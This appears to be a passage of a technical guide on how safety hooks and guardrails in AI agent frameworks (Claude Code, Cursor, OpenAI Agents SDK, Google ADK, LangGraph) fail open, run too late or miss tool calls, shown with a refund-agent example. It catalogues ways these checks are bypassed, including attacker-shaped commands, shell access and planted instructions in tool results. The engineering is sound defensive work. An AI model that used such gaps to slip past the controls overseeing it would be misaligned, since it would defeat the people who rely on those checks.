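When a script, HTTP or MCP hook on `PreToolUse` times out, Claude Code cancels it, discards its output and passes the call to the permission rules. If the payment records lookup hangs, the refund agent waits ten minutes and then continues without the check.

Anthropic's defaults for hook timeouts are inconsistent. In the Agent SDK, a developer can write a hook as a function inside the application, and if that function times out before a tool call, the SDK blocks the call. Anthropic explains that a function that checks prompts may be a policy gate and so must not fail open. The same reasoning applies to many hook scripts. Claude Code blocks a switch to another model when the hook guarding the switch times out, but it lets a shell command through when the command's hook times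 out.

HTTP hooks have a problem similar to the one with exit codes. To deny a call, the web service has to return a success status, such as 200, with the denial in the body. Claude Code treats a failed connection or any status outside the 200s as a non-blocking error. A web developer might naturally answer a forbidden refund with status 403, but that response wouldn't block the refund.

A hook can get its verdict by calling a tool on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. If the tool reports an error or the server isn't connected, Claude Code again continues. The hook never starts a login, so it can't use a server that requires one until somebody signs in by hand.

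### Replies the agent cannot read

A hook can also reach the right verdict and lose it on the way back. In Cursor, a `beforeShellExecution` hook inspects shell commands before they run. A user reported in the forum thread *beforeShellExecution hook* that a hook written to block `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository, worked for the plain command but not for some longer ones. The script built its reply by pasting the command into a JSON template:

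```bash
cat << EOF
{
  "permission": "deny",
  "agent_message": "Blocked command: $command"
}
EOF
```

The user then tried a command that committed work with a message and pushed it. The check recognised the push and printed "deny", but the quotation marks around the message ended the JSON string in its reply early, and the line breaks in the message are illegal inside a JSON string. Cursor couldn't parse the reply, so it ran the command.

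An ordinary commit can get past this hook by accident because commit messages normally come in quotation marks, and an attacker who can influence the command could get past it at will. The user worked around this by building the reply with `jq`, a command-line tool that escapes special characters properly.

Cursor's staff agreed that "fail-open behavior is the wrong default" for security hooks and passed the complaint to the development team.

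Cursor has since become stricter in at least one respect. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a user complains that version 3.4.17, built in May 2026, treats a reply of `null` as invalid and blocks the action, which earlier versions allowed. The first user wanted stricter handling like this, although `null` isn't the same as broken JSON. Cursor's documentation still describes the old rule for hooks that crash, under which code 2 blocks the action and any other failure code lets it proceed.

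Cursor also has a `failClosed` setting, which blocks the action when a hook fails. Developers have to turn it on, and the security product integration documented in *cursor hooks api* sets it to `false`. The same page sets the timeout to 5000, which it says is in milliseconds, but an example in Cursor's own documentation uses 30, which makes sense only in seconds. If Cursor counts in seconds, the integration's hook has about 83 minutes to respond instead of five seconds.

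Claude Code handles broken JSON much as Cursor did. If a hook exits with code 0 and prints an object that doesn't parse, the action goes ahead by default, although the transcript shows an error. Two related mistakes produce no error. In the first, which Anthropic describes, a shell profile prints a greeting such as "Shell ready" whenever a shell starts. The hook's output then begins with the greeting instead of a brace, so Claude Code reads all of it as plain text and ignores the denial. In the second, the hook puts `permissionDecision` at the top level of the JSON instead of inside `hookSpecificOutput`, and Claude Code ignores the field.

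### Matchers that match nothing

A hook does nothing if its matcher doesn't match the tool's name. Claude Code includes the server's name in the name of each MCP tool, so if the shop connects its payment service as a server called `shop`, the refund tool becomes `mcp__shop__issue_refund`. A developer who wants to check every tool on that server might write `mcp__shop` as the matcher, but that matches no tools, so the hook never runs.

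This happens because Claude Code treats a matcher as an exact tool name if it contains only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, spaces, commas and vertical bars. Any other character makes the matcher a regular expression, a pattern that can match part of a name. The developer needs `mcp__shop__.*`, where `.*` stands for any text. Anthropic gives the same warning about `mcp__memory`.

Tool names can also change after someone has written a correct matcher. If the shop later packages its server in a plugin, Claude Code adds the plugin's name to the tool's name, and the old matcher stops working. On a Windows machine without Git Bash (the Bash shell that comes with Git for Windows), Claude Code uses a tool called `PowerShell` instead of `Bash`, so a hook that matches only `Bash` never fires.

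A correct matcher can still miss an action that isn't a tool call. When a user mentions a file with `@`, Claude Code inserts the contents directly into the prompt, so a hook on the `Read` tool doesn't run.

These mistakes are harder to notice than a crash because a hook that was never called produces no error. Some users report the same symptom even with a correct matcher. Theory Delta's *Claude Code hooks fire unreliably* (2026), a catalogue of user reports, cites issue 6305, in which hooks intermittently fail to run and leave nothing in the log. The issue was still open in March 2026.

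A hook that seems not to fire may be crashing. In *Cursor-agent CLI never invokes hooks.json on Linux (2026.08.11)*, Pingul reported that Cursor's command-line agent ignored hooks on Linux that worked on a Mac. Cursor's staff found that the agent was starting the hooks, but some then exited with code 127.

### Moving a hook to another agent

Developers of coding agents have copied one another's hook systems so closely that a script can look portable when it isn't. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, also calls hooks before a tool runs, and a hook can block the tool by returning "deny". According to the March 2026 blog post *github copilot cli tips tricks part 4*, a hook that times out or exits with any code other than 0 never blocks anything. The default time limit is 30 seconds. This behavior is intentional, according to the post, because a broken script shouldn't bring down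 the user's workflow.

If that account is complete, a script that relies on exit code 2 would protect a project in Claude Code but not in Copilot CLI. The input can differ as well. GitHub's *cli hooks reference* explains that a hook registered as `preToolUse` receives the tool's name in the field `toolName`, but one registered as `PreToolUse`, with a capital P, receives field names in a different style. A script that reads the wrong field gets no tool name and may skip the check.

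Snowflake, a data company, has a coding agent that uses many of Claude Code's event names. In both products, a `PreToolUse` hook can block. But Snowflake lists `Setup` as blockable and `PreCompact`, which fires before the agent summarises a long conversation, as not blockable. In Claude Code, hooks can block `PreCompact` but not `Setup`.

Even when a hook correctly denies an action, the agent may still carry it out. In March 2026, a Cursor user reported in *Hooks returning deny do not seem to block tool execution* that the agent could read files outside the project despite a hook that forbade it. Cursor's staff confirmed that the hook ran and returned "deny" but that the agent didn't apply the decision to file reads.

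### The onFailure setting

Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code has let developers choose what a broken hook does. The setting is called `onFailure`, and it applies to script and HTTP hooks:

```json
{
  "type": "command",
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/check-refund.js"],
  "onFailure": "block"
}
```

With `"block"`, a failure before a tool call has the same effect as exit code 2. With `"continue"`, the action goes ahead. If the developer omits the setting, Claude Code normally defaults to `"continue"`.

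Windows without Git Bash is an exception. There, Claude Code passes hook commands to PowerShell by default, and if such a hook fails before a tool call with `onFailure` unset, Claude Code can block the call. Once somebody installs Git for Windows, the same hook fails open and the call proceeds. A developer who tested the hook on a machine without Git Bash would have no reason to expect that, so Anthropic recommends explicitly setting `onFailure` to `"block"`.

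The setting covers the faults that Claude Code can detect:

| Fault in a `PreToolUse` hook | `onFailure` unset | `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| The script is missing or cannot start | Does not block | Blocks |
| The script exits with code 1 and prints no JSON | Does not block | Blocks |
| The hook times out | Does not block | Blocks |
| The hook prints broken JSON | Does not block | Blocks |
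| The web service is down or returns an error | Does not block | Blocks |
| The hook's own MCP server is not connected | Does not block | Setting not available |
| A greeting comes before the JSON | Does not block | Does not block |
| The script hides its own error and exits with code 0 | Does not block | Does not block |
| The matcher matches no tool | Does not block | Does not block |

It would have stopped the tool calls in issue 81458, and it would make the shop's Python hook work as its author intended. It also makes Claude Code block the call if a script prints a valid "allow" but exits with code 1, because the run now counts as a failure. A script that uses code 1 for harmless warnings needs changing first. Anthropic suggests testing the setup by leaving the script missing and asking Claude to run a command such as `ls`.

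The setting has no effect on hooks that run in the background, because those can't block anything in the first place.

Scripts that hide their own errors are a bigger gap than they may appear. Anthropic's `block-rm.sh` is an example. It uses `jq` to extract the command from the JSON and then searches the result for `rm -rf`. If `jq` isn't installed, the result is an empty string. The search finds nothing, and the script exits with code 0. Claude Code sees a hook with no objection, so `onFailure` never comes into play. Anthropic does tell readers to install `jq`, but a colleague who copies the project to a new machine may not have read that. A small change closes the gap:

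```bash
COMMAND=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command') || exit 2
```

Developers sometimes write the lenient version on purpose. The hook in *Hook silently fails when rtk not in Claude Code's restricted PATH* (2026) rewrites shell commands with a program called `rtk`. If the hook can't find `rtk`, it exits with code 0, and the commands run unmodified without a warning. This is a nuisance when the hook only rewrites commands, but a safety check written the same way would stop working without anyone knowing.

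Cursor's `failClosed` has the same limit. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a user had turned the setting on, but forbidden calls still went through on Windows. Cursor's staff traced the problem to a byte-order mark, an invisible character that Cursor added to the start of the JSON input. The script couldn't parse the input, and its own error handler returned "allow". When the user tested the script by hand, the input had no byte-order mark and the script correctly denied the call.

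### Scripts that block everything

Exit code 2 can also block tool calls by mistake, because some programs return it for unrelated reasons. Bash, for example, exits with code 2 when a script contains a syntax error. As *7 Common Hook Mistakes* points out, one missing word in a hook script can block every tool call that the hook matches. An empty matcher matches all tools, including the ones Claude would need to read and repair the script. A companion page, *Hook Exit Codes*, warns that this can lock an entire session.

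The user can still recover by correcting the script in an ordinary editor or removing the hook from the settings file. Running `bash -n` on the script beforehand finds syntax errors without executing it, and a narrow matcher limits which tool calls are affected by any errors that check misses.

The result of a wrong path also depends on the language, rather than on a choice by the hook's author. Python exits with code 2 when it can't open a script, so a hook that runs `python3` with a mistyped path blocks every matching call. The same mistake gives code 1 with `node` and 127 with a shell script, and the calls go ahead.

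Setting `onFailure` to `"block"` deliberately accepts some of this risk, since a missing script then stops the work it was meant to check. That is the right choice for refunds, but on a hook that only formats code, a missing formatter would hold up the project.

### Permission rules for hard limits

Anthropic advises developers to enforce a hard allow or deny through Claude Code's permission system rather than a hook, because the hook's `if` filter is only a best effort at working out what a shell command will do. Claude Code runs the hook anyway when it can't determine which commands a line contains, but a permission rule still has fewer ways to fail because Claude Code evaluates it directly, with no script to find, no reply to parse and no time limit. A deny rule also applies when a hook has returned "allow".

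A permission rule can express only a pattern. "Never call `issue_refund`" works as a deny rule, but "refund each order only once" requires code that checks the payment records. To enforce the second rule, a shop could keep the hook, with `onFailure` set to `"block"`, and add a permission rule that makes Claude Code ask a member of staff before every refund. If the hook fails in a way that the setting doesn't cover, a person still sees the request.

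In its guide, Anthropic includes a hook that stops Claude's editing tools from changing `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, but notes that Claude could still change the file with a shell command. A permission rule that denies access to the file blocks some of those commands but not all. For the rest, Anthropic points to sandboxing, which limits the files a command can write to, however the command is phrased.

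## When a guardrail runs and which calls it covers

A guardrail runs inside the framework, so it avoids most of the faults that disable hook scripts, such as a mistyped path or a misread printed reply. But under the OpenAI Agents SDK's default settings, a guardrail that works correctly can still finish after the action it was meant to stop, or never check that action.

### The parallel default

The Python version of the SDK also starts input guardrails at the same time as the agent by default, and OpenAI again warns that tools may run before a guardrail detects a problem. The `run_in_parallel` setting controls this in Python, and `runInParallel` controls it in JavaScript.

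Suppose the shop adds an input guardrail that uses a small model to check whether a message looks fraudulent. A dishonest customer sends an order number, an amount and a convincing story, and the main model calls `issue_refund` straight away. The guardrail takes 900 ms, the main model 500 ms and the refund tool 100 ms (these timings are invented).

| Time | Guardrail | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Starts | The model starts |
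| 500 ms | Still running | The model proposes the refund and the SDK starts the tool |
| 600 ms | Still running | The payment has gone out |
| 900 ms | Trips, and the SDK raises an exception | The run ends, 300 ms after the payment |

The guardrail returned the correct result, and the application received the exception. If the shop counts tripwires as blocked requests, its records will wrongly list this refund as prevented.

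The developer can make the agent wait:

```python
@input_guardrail(run_in_parallel=False)
async def fraud_check(ctx, agent, input):
    ...
```

With the blocking setting, the guardrail runs alone for 900 ms and trips, so the agent never starts. But honest customers wait longer. Under the default, their refund finishes at 600 ms and the guardrail at 900 ms. With blocking, the model doesn't start until 900 ms and the refund finishes at 1,500 ms. The refund arrives 900 ms later than under the default, and the refund and the check are both done 600 ms later.

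Under the default, the guardrail stops the refund only if its tripwire triggers before the refund starts. If the model calls `look_up_order` first and needs another 500 ms to propose the refund, the refund can't start before 1,100 ms, and the tripwire triggers in time. With a faster model, the refund could start before the tripwire triggers, even if the guardrail is unchanged.

Testing is a poor way to find the problem. If the guardrail finishes first 95 times in 100, a developer who tries ten fraudulent messages has about a 60% chance of seeing all ten blocked.

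### How the blocking option arrived

Developers noticed the race early. rach (2025) submitted a change to the SDK, *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, using the example of an agent with access to a file system and a guardrail against deleting files. A maintainer closed the proposal three days later because the behaviour was intended and documented, and suggested running the check in ordinary Python code before starting the agent.

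adeelmc, in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, reported something worse in version 0.1.0. Traces in OpenAI's dashboard showed tools running after the SDK had raised the exception. OpenAI's warning covers a refund that starts at 500 ms, before the tripwire. It doesn't cover one that starts at 950 ms, when the SDK already knows the verdict. One possible cause is that in Python an exception in one concurrent task doesn't necessarily stop the others, so the code has to cancel them. This is a single user's report with a screenshot and no code to reproduce it, though users had also complained in issue 889 that tools ran despite a tripwire.

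Pull request 1914 proposed running the guardrails first. Pull request 1986 shipped instead, adding the `run_in_parallel` parameter and keeping parallel execution as the default. NewReleases, a site that republishes release notes, lists 1986 but not 1914 under version 0.6.0, which was out by 19 November 2025.

Upgrading to 0.6.0 therefore didn't cause existing guardrails to block. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, a log of breaking changes, doesn't mention the new option in its entry for 0.6.0, and it lists no change to the guardrail default up to version 0.13.0. Leaving out the option is reasonable, since an optional parameter breaks nothing. But a developer who had reported the race and followed only that log wouldn't have learned about the remedy.

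NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*, from spring 2026, lists a later fix that stops tool execution in streamed runs after a "known" input tripwire. The refund in the timeline above would still go out, because no tripwire has fired by 500 ms.

Developers who copy OpenAI's samples get different settings depending on the sample. One in the Python guide uses a bare `@input_guardrail`, which runs the guardrail in parallel with the agent. OpenAI now also has a general guide to guardrails and human review, whose Python and JavaScript samples use blocking execution. The JavaScript guide's sample also uses blocking execution, but its condition is backwards. It trips when the message is *not* math homework, so the equation that should trigger the guardrail gets through.

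### When starting early is sound

After closing the proposal, the maintainer told rach that the guardrail runs in parallel with the agent to reduce latency. Most messages pass the guardrail, and when one does, the agent has already made progress. With the timings above, the shop would save 600 ms on every honest request whose first step is a refund.

Running a guardrail in parallel with the agent works well when a tripwire wastes only computation, such as the tokens a support agent uses when it starts answering a homework question and then stops. But this default doesn't suit the first purpose given in OpenAI's Python guide, which is to stop malicious users from running up costs on an expensive model. The expensive model starts anyway, as the guide acknowledges in parentheses.

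The tradeoff is bad for an agent whose first step can move money, but usually acceptable for one that can only read. Even a read-only agent can leak data, because a web search sends its query to an outside service. A manipulated agent could put customer data in that query before the tripwire fires.

A framework could also run the model alongside the guardrail but hold any tool calls until the guardrail passes. With the same invented timings, this would recover most of the speed:

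| Arrangement | Fraudulent refund | Honest refund finishes | Refund and check both finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in parallel | Paid at 600 ms | 600 ms | 900 ms |
| Guardrail first | Never paid | 1,500 ms | 1,500 ms |
| Model in parallel, tools wait | Never paid | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms |

dsfaccini (2026), in *feat: input and output guardrails*, proposed something close to this for Pydantic AI, another Python agent framework. The input guard runs before the model by default. In its optional parallel mode, the guard runs alongside the first model request, and dsfaccini gives wasted tokens as the price. If the framework also keeps the model's reply back until the guard has finished, no tool can start early.

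The OpenAI SDK has no such setting for input guardrails, but a developer can get a similar result by leaving the input guardrail in parallel mode and attaching a separate check to `issue_refund`. The input guardrail then screens for off-topic or abusive messages, where a late verdict does little harm. This works only if the tool check can recognise an improper refund from the order and the amount. If the evidence of fraud is in the wording of the message, the input guardrail has to run in blocking mode.

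### Streaming and text already shown

An output guardrail checks the final answer, so it can't run until the agent has finished, and OpenAI offers no setting to run it in parallel with the agent. Many applications stream a reply, showing it to the user while the model is still writing, so the user sees text the guardrail hasn't checked. Without streaming, the application can wait for the guardrail before it shows anything.

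With streaming, the text is already on the screen when the output guardrail checks it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reply takes three seconds to write, a card number appears after one second, and the guardrail needs 0.9 seconds once the reply is finished. The tripwire fires at 3.9 seconds, when the card number has been visible for 2.9 seconds. The application can then remove the message, but the customer may already have read the number.

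In *Enabling streaming in the OpenAI Agents SDK means your guardrails no longer block anything* (2026), Theory Delta reviews the source code of version 0.11.1, without running it, and concludes that guardrails in a streamed run only report after the fact. It notes that OpenAI closed GitHub issue 300, which was about this, as not planned. This is true of output guardrails and of input guardrails left in parallel. But a blocking input guardrail, an option since version 0.6.0, finishes before the agent starts, so there is no text to stream yet. Tool guardrails also still run before their tools.

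Theory Delta recommends turning streaming off and claims that the guarantee then holds. This keeps users from seeing text before it is checked, but a parallel input guardrail can still trip after the refund has gone out. Only the blocking setting, or a check on the refund tool itself, delays the refund until the check passes.

OpenAI's separate Guardrails library is stricter about when input checks run. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* says that the library's input guardrails finish before the user sees any output, even when the application streams. Its output guardrails run alongside the stream, so a violation may appear briefly before a guardrail trips. Streaming is off by default, and OpenAI recommends leaving it off where compliance matters. A developer who moves from this library to the Agents SDK could easily assume that input guardrails run at the same point there.

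An application can also filter the stream before displaying it, which Theory Delta suggests as an alternative. The added delay depends on the rule. A filter that catches card numbers has to hold back only about twenty characters at a time, because a sixteen-digit number with spaces is nineteen characters long. But checking whether a reply promises a refund that the shop never approved may require the whole reply, which would remove most of the benefit of streaming.

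### A chain of three agents

In a handoff, one agent passes the conversation to another, which continues the same run. The OpenAI SDK runs input guardrails only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. Tool guardrails run whichever agent calls the tool.

Suppose the shop replaces its single agent with three. A triage agent reads the message and looks up the order, a refund agent issues the refund, and a closing agent writes the reply. The developer gives each agent its own input and output guardrails and attaches a tool guardrail to both `look_up_order` and `issue_refund`. For a customer who passes through all three agents, these checks run:

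| Agent | Its input guardrail | Its output guardrail | Tool guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Runs on the customer's message | Does not run | Run on `look_up_order` |
| Refund | Does not run | Does not run | Run on `issue_refund` |
| Closing | Does not run | Runs on the final reply | No tools to check |

Four of the six agent-level guardrails never run, including both of those on the agent that moves the money. If the developer had put the fraud check on that agent, where it seems to belong, it would have had no effect on this customer's refund. The blocking setting wouldn't help, because the SDK never calls the guardrail.

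OpenAI's reason for this rule is that input guardrails are meant for user input, which only the first agent receives directly. OpenAI attaches guardrails to agents instead of to the whole run because different agents tend to need different guardrails, and because this keeps related code together. This makes the code easier to read, but a guardrail in the refund agent's definition can look as if it protects that agent when it doesn't.

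A unit test can reinforce the mistake. When a developer tests the refund agent by itself, it is both the first and the last agent in the run, so both of its guardrails work. Neither guardrail works when the triage agent runs before it and the closing agent runs after it.

Coverage can also change during one conversation. If the customer writes again and the application starts a new run with the refund agent, that agent's input guardrail runs instead of the triage agent's. If the refund agent answers the customer instead of handing off to another agent, its output guardrail runs. A developer who wants the same check on every message or reply therefore needs to attach it to every agent that can start or finish a run.

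Input guardrails also don't check text the agent receives later. If an attacker has planted instructions in a note in the order record, `look_up_order` returns that text to the model after the customer's message has passed the guardrail. A tool guardrail that runs after `look_up_order` can replace the result before it reaches the model. Arcjet also points to `callModelInputFilter`, a separate SDK setting that filters what goes to the model.

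### Tools that guardrails do not cover

OpenAI advises developers who need a check on every custom tool call to put it next to the tool that creates the side effect. For the shop, the check could look like this:

```python
@tool_input_guardrail
def refund_guard(data):
    args = json.loads(data.context.tool_arguments or "{}")
    record = payment_records.get(args["order_id"])
    if record.already_refunded:
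        return ToolGuardrailFunctionOutput.reject_content(
            "This order already has a refund."
        )
    return ToolGuardrailFunctionOutput.allow()

@function_tool(tool_input_guardrails=[refund_guard])
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount)
```

The tool waits for `refund_guard`, so if the lookup takes 20 ms, the refund in the earlier timeline finishes at 620 ms instead of 600 ms. Messages that don't lead to a refund aren't delayed.

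Besides the hosted and built-in tools that bypass tool guardrails, the Python guide excludes handoffs and agents used as tools:

| Call | Examples | Why tool guardrails do not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | Triage passes the customer to the refund agent | The SDK processes handoffs separately |
| Hosted tool | Web search, file search, code interpreter, image generation, hosted MCP | Hosted tools don't use the guardrail pipeline |
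| Built-in execution tool | Shell, computer control, patching files | These tools don't use it either |
| Agent used as a tool | A manager agent calls the refund agent through `as_tool()` | `as_tool()` has no option for attaching them |

Tool guardrails don't apply to handoffs. A developer reading a trace might expect them to, because OpenAI says a handoff appears to the model much like a function. The shop can't use a tool guardrail to stop the triage agent from sending a suspicious customer to the refund agent, but it can still check the refund.

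The gap for hosted MCP matters more because a developer can create it by accident when reorganising code. If the shop moves `issue_refund` from a Python function to a payment server and connects that server as a hosted tool, the model can still request refunds, but `refund_guard` no longer runs. A shell tool can also bypass the guardrail, because an agent that can run commands and find the payment service's credentials can send a refund request without calling `issue_refund`.

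When the manager calls the refund agent through `as_tool()`, no tool guardrail runs on that call, but one still runs when the refund agent calls `issue_refund`. Attaching the check to the innermost tool therefore covers both handoffs and nested agents.

OpenAI's table of controls lists human approval as the recommended control for actions that tool guardrails miss, and its listed uses include shell commands and sensitive MCP actions. An approval pause also works after a handoff or inside an agent used as a tool.

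Even on a covered tool, a guardrail may check the wrong argument. OpenAI's samples include one that blocks calls containing `sk-`, the start of a typical API key. The Python version searches all the arguments, but the JavaScript version searches only an argument called `text` and allows the call if that argument is missing. If the JavaScript version were attached to a tool whose argument is called `message`, it would run on every call without blocking any.

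### Google ADK and Pydantic AI

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) calls its equivalent checks callbacks, and they have no parallel mode. Google's *Types of Callbacks* describes functions that run immediately before an agent, a model request or a tool call. The framework waits for the callback, then runs or skips the step depending on what the callback returns. A callback on the refund agent runs wherever that agent sits in the chain, and tool callbacks cover both ordinary functions and agents used as tools.

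A callback before a tool call returns `None` to let the tool run, or a dictionary to skip it and use the dictionary as the result. An empty dictionary also skips the tool, but this changes if the developer registers more than one callback:

```python
before_tool_callback=[refund_policy, log_call]
```

ADK runs the callbacks in order and stops at the first one that returns a non-empty value. If `refund_policy` refuses the refund by returning `{}`, ADK moves on to `log_call`. If `log_call` returns `None`, ADK takes that as the final result of the callbacks and pays the refund. A policy that blocked correctly by itself would stop working when someone added logging after it. Returning a dictionary that contains a reason avoids this.

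A Google callback that runs after an agent can add text to the reply but can't replace it, although comments in Google's sample code describe it as replacing the output. To keep a card number out of the reply, the developer needs to use the callback that runs after each model response.

An agent callback covers one agent, so a developer with three agents has to remember to add it to each one. Google's *Plugins* explains that a developer registers a plugin only once, on the runner (the object that executes the agents), and that it then applies to every agent, model request and tool call the runner manages. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* recommends plugins for security policies that aren't specific to one agent. In the three-agent shop, one plugin would check `issue_refund` no matter which agent called it, as long as every part of the application used a runner with the plugin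 installed.

Plugins run before agent callbacks, and if a plugin returns a value, ADK skips the corresponding agent callback. This is harmless when the plugin is refusing a call, but Google also suggests using plugins for caching. If a plugin returns a saved result for `look_up_order`, and the check that the customer owns the order is an agent callback, ADK skips the check and the saved record reaches the model. Putting the check in a plugin registered before the caching plugin should prevent this.

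The guards that dsfaccini proposed for Pydantic AI are safer than OpenAI's in timing but similar in reach:

| | OpenAI Agents SDK | Google ADK | Pydantic AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default timing of the input check | Alongside the agent | Before the agent or model request | Before the first model request |
| How often it runs | Once, for the first agent | Before each model request, for a model callback | Once per run |
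| Tool calls | Function tools with a guardrail attached | Tools that the agent requests, or all tools on the runner with a plugin | Not part of these guards |

The Pydantic AI input guard checks only the original user prompt, so, like the one in OpenAI's SDK, it misses text that arrives later through a tool. Its output guard checks only the final output, so streamed text reaches the caller before the guard checks it. The proposal lets a guard remove sensitive text from a prompt only in blocking mode. In parallel mode, the model has already started processing the original prompt, so allowing removal there could mislead a developer.

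A reviewer of the proposal also noticed that other extensions could change the prompt after the guard had approved it. dsfaccini moved the input guard to the innermost position, so it runs after those extensions and checks the prompt the model will receive.

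## Supersteps and the merging of shared state

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a setting determines whether an input guardrail runs before the agent or alongside it. LangGraph has no such setting, because it treats a check like any other node. The developer sets the order by adding edges, and the check usually writes its verdict to an ordinary field in the shared state. Whether that verdict stops a refund depends on when LangGraph runs each node and how it merges the nodes' results.

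### How a superstep works

LangGraph's runtime, Pregel, is named after a Google algorithm for large parallel computations on graphs. Each superstep begins with planning, in which LangGraph selects the nodes to run. In the first superstep it selects the nodes that receive the input, and in later ones it selects the nodes with an incoming edge from a node that has just finished. The selected nodes run in parallel on the state as it stood at the start of the superstep, and LangGraph then applies their updates together. If the graph has a checkpointer, LangGraph saves the updated state as a checkpoint. The cycle repeats until there are no more nodes to run.

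This makes runs easier to reason about, since a node never reads a half-finished set of changes. But a check can't use the state to signal a node that has already started.

### A flag that arrives too late

In this version of the shop's graph, the check and the refund both start from the customer's request, with `blocked` set to `False`:

```python
def check_refund(state):
    record = payment_records.get(state["order_id"])
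    return {"blocked": record.already_refunded}

def issue_refund(state):
    if not state["blocked"]:
        payments.refund(state["order_id"], state["amount"])

builder.add_edge(START, "check_refund")
builder.add_edge(START, "issue_refund")
```

When the shop has already refunded an order, `check_refund` returns `blocked=True`. But `issue_refund` runs in the same superstep, so it still reads `blocked` as `False` and issues a second refund. LangGraph applies the update only after the superstep ends, so the final state shows `blocked=True` even though the refund went through.

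This check would fail to stop the refund even if it finished in a millisecond and the refund took a minute, whereas a parallel guardrail in the OpenAI SDK can stop an action if it finishes soon enough. Because the failure doesn't depend on timing, one test with an improper refund will always trigger it, which makes the fault easier to find. The test has to look at the payments, because the final state suggests that the check worked.

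*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) reproduced the same effect on unmodified LangGraph. One node edited a text while another summarised it in the same superstep. The graph saved a summary of the old text and raised no error. The test used fixed functions instead of a language model, so the stale summary came from the framework's scheduling.

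An edge from the check to the refund fixes the order:

```python
builder.add_edge(START, "check_refund")
builder.add_edge("check_refund", "issue_refund")
```

Now `issue_refund` runs in the next superstep and reads `True`. The edge only makes the flag visible, and the `if` statement still has to act on it. A conditional edge takes that decision out of the refund node, so a blocked refund never reaches it:

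```python
def after_check(state):
    return "staff_review" if state["blocked"] else "issue_refund"

builder.add_conditional_edges("check_refund", after_check)
```

A developer who adds the conditional edge must also delete the old fixed edge. LangChain's *Graph API* warns that mixing fixed edges with dynamic routing from the same node can run both paths. If the fixed edge stays, a denied refund goes to both `staff_review` and `issue_refund` in the same superstep. The same thing happens when a node sets the next node by returning a `Command`, because its fixed edges still apply.

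### Branches of different lengths

Two checks can both have an edge to the refund and still not both run before it. Atomic Object's *LangGraph's Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think* shows that when two parallel branches have different lengths, the node where they meet runs twice. If the shop's fraud check needs two nodes and its order check needs one, the run looks like this:

| Superstep | Nodes that run |
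|---|---|
| 1 | `read_request` |
| 2 | `check_order` and `fetch_history` |
| 3 | `issue_refund` and `score_fraud` |
| 4 | `issue_refund` again |

The edge from `check_order` triggers `issue_refund` while `score_fraud` is still running. The edge from `score_fraud` then triggers `issue_refund` again, so an honest customer may be refunded twice.

A join edge makes the refund wait for both checks:

```python
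builder.add_edge(["check_order", "score_fraud"], "issue_refund")
```

Atomic Object points out that if one of the listed nodes never finishes, the joined node never runs. For a refund, this means the graph fails closed, though it might be a nuisance elsewhere. LangGraph also has deferred nodes, which run only after all parallel branches have completed, according to LangChain's *Deferred nodes in LangGraph*.

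Branches don't have separate copies of the state either. In the forum thread *Why does LangGraph merge state from parallel branches instead of branch isolation?*, a user was surprised that a node in one branch could read updates from another branch that hadn't finished. This sharing can make a badly wired check work. If `prepare_refund` runs beside `check_refund` and leads to `issue_refund`, `check_refund` sets the flag one superstep before the payment. But if a colleague later merges `prepare_refund` into `issue_refund` to simplify the code, `issue_refund` runs in the same superstep as `check_refund` and can't read the flag.

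### Two reviewers and one field

Many developers would want more than one opinion on a refund. In the next example, two reviewer nodes run in the same superstep and write to a field called `verdict`. One returns "allow" and the other returns "deny". The result depends on the field's reducer and sometimes on the order in which LangGraph applies the updates:

| Rule for `verdict` | "allow" applied first | "deny" applied first | Effect on the refund |
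|---|---|---|---|
| No reducer | The run stops | The run stops | Not paid |
| Last write wins | `"deny"` | `"allow"` | Depends on the order |
| Append to a list | `["allow", "deny"]` | `["deny", "allow"]` | Depends on how the next node reads the list |
| Logical OR on "deny" | `"deny"` | `"deny"` | Not paid |

With no reducer, LangGraph raises an `INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE` error. LangChain explains that a field without a reducer can't take values from several nodes in one step, because it is unclear how to combine them. The error stops the refund here only because the refund belongs to a later superstep, which never starts. If the refund ran in the same superstep as the reviewers, the error would come too late to stop it, because LangGraph combines updates only after the nodes have run.

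This protection probably won't survive development. LangGraph raises the error whenever both reviewers write to the field, even if both return "allow", so the first honest refund fails too. The developer then looks up the error and finds LangChain's advice to define a reducer. That is sound advice for most fields, but the shortest function that removes the error may be one that keeps the newest value:

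```python
def latest(left, right):
    return right
```

This produces the second row of the table. LangChain's older guide *How to create branches for parallel node execution* warns that updates from a parallel superstep may not arrive in a consistent order. A test could therefore pass because "deny" was applied last, even though the order may be different in production.

An appending reducer keeps both verdicts. Khan's machine-checked proof, based on a model of LangGraph's state updates, shows that a field with such a reducer never loses a contribution. The outcome still depends on how the next node checks the list. Blocking the refund when `"deny" in verdicts` is true works, but checking `verdicts[-1] == "deny"` makes the result depend on order again, and paying when `"allow" in verdicts` is true issues the refund despite the denial.

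A reducer can enforce the rule that a single denial is enough:

```python
def any_deny(left, right):
    return "deny" if "deny" in (left, right) else right
```

This merge rule gives the same answer whichever verdict comes first, but it treats a missing verdict as no objection. If one reviewer catches its own exception and returns nothing, the other's "allow" is the only verdict and the refund goes out.

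Khan reports that a merging reducer fixes the stale summary as well as the error. It doesn't fix a late flag like the shop's, because `issue_refund` has already read the old value and paid by the time LangGraph applies the reducer.

### A later node that overwrites a denial

Two writes to a field without a reducer cause an error only if they happen in the same superstep. In different supersteps, the second silently replaces the first. These two checks run one after the other:

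```python
def check_duplicate(state):
    record = payment_records.get(state["order_id"])
    return {"blocked": record.already_refunded}

def check_amount(state):
    return {"blocked": state["amount"] > 200}
```

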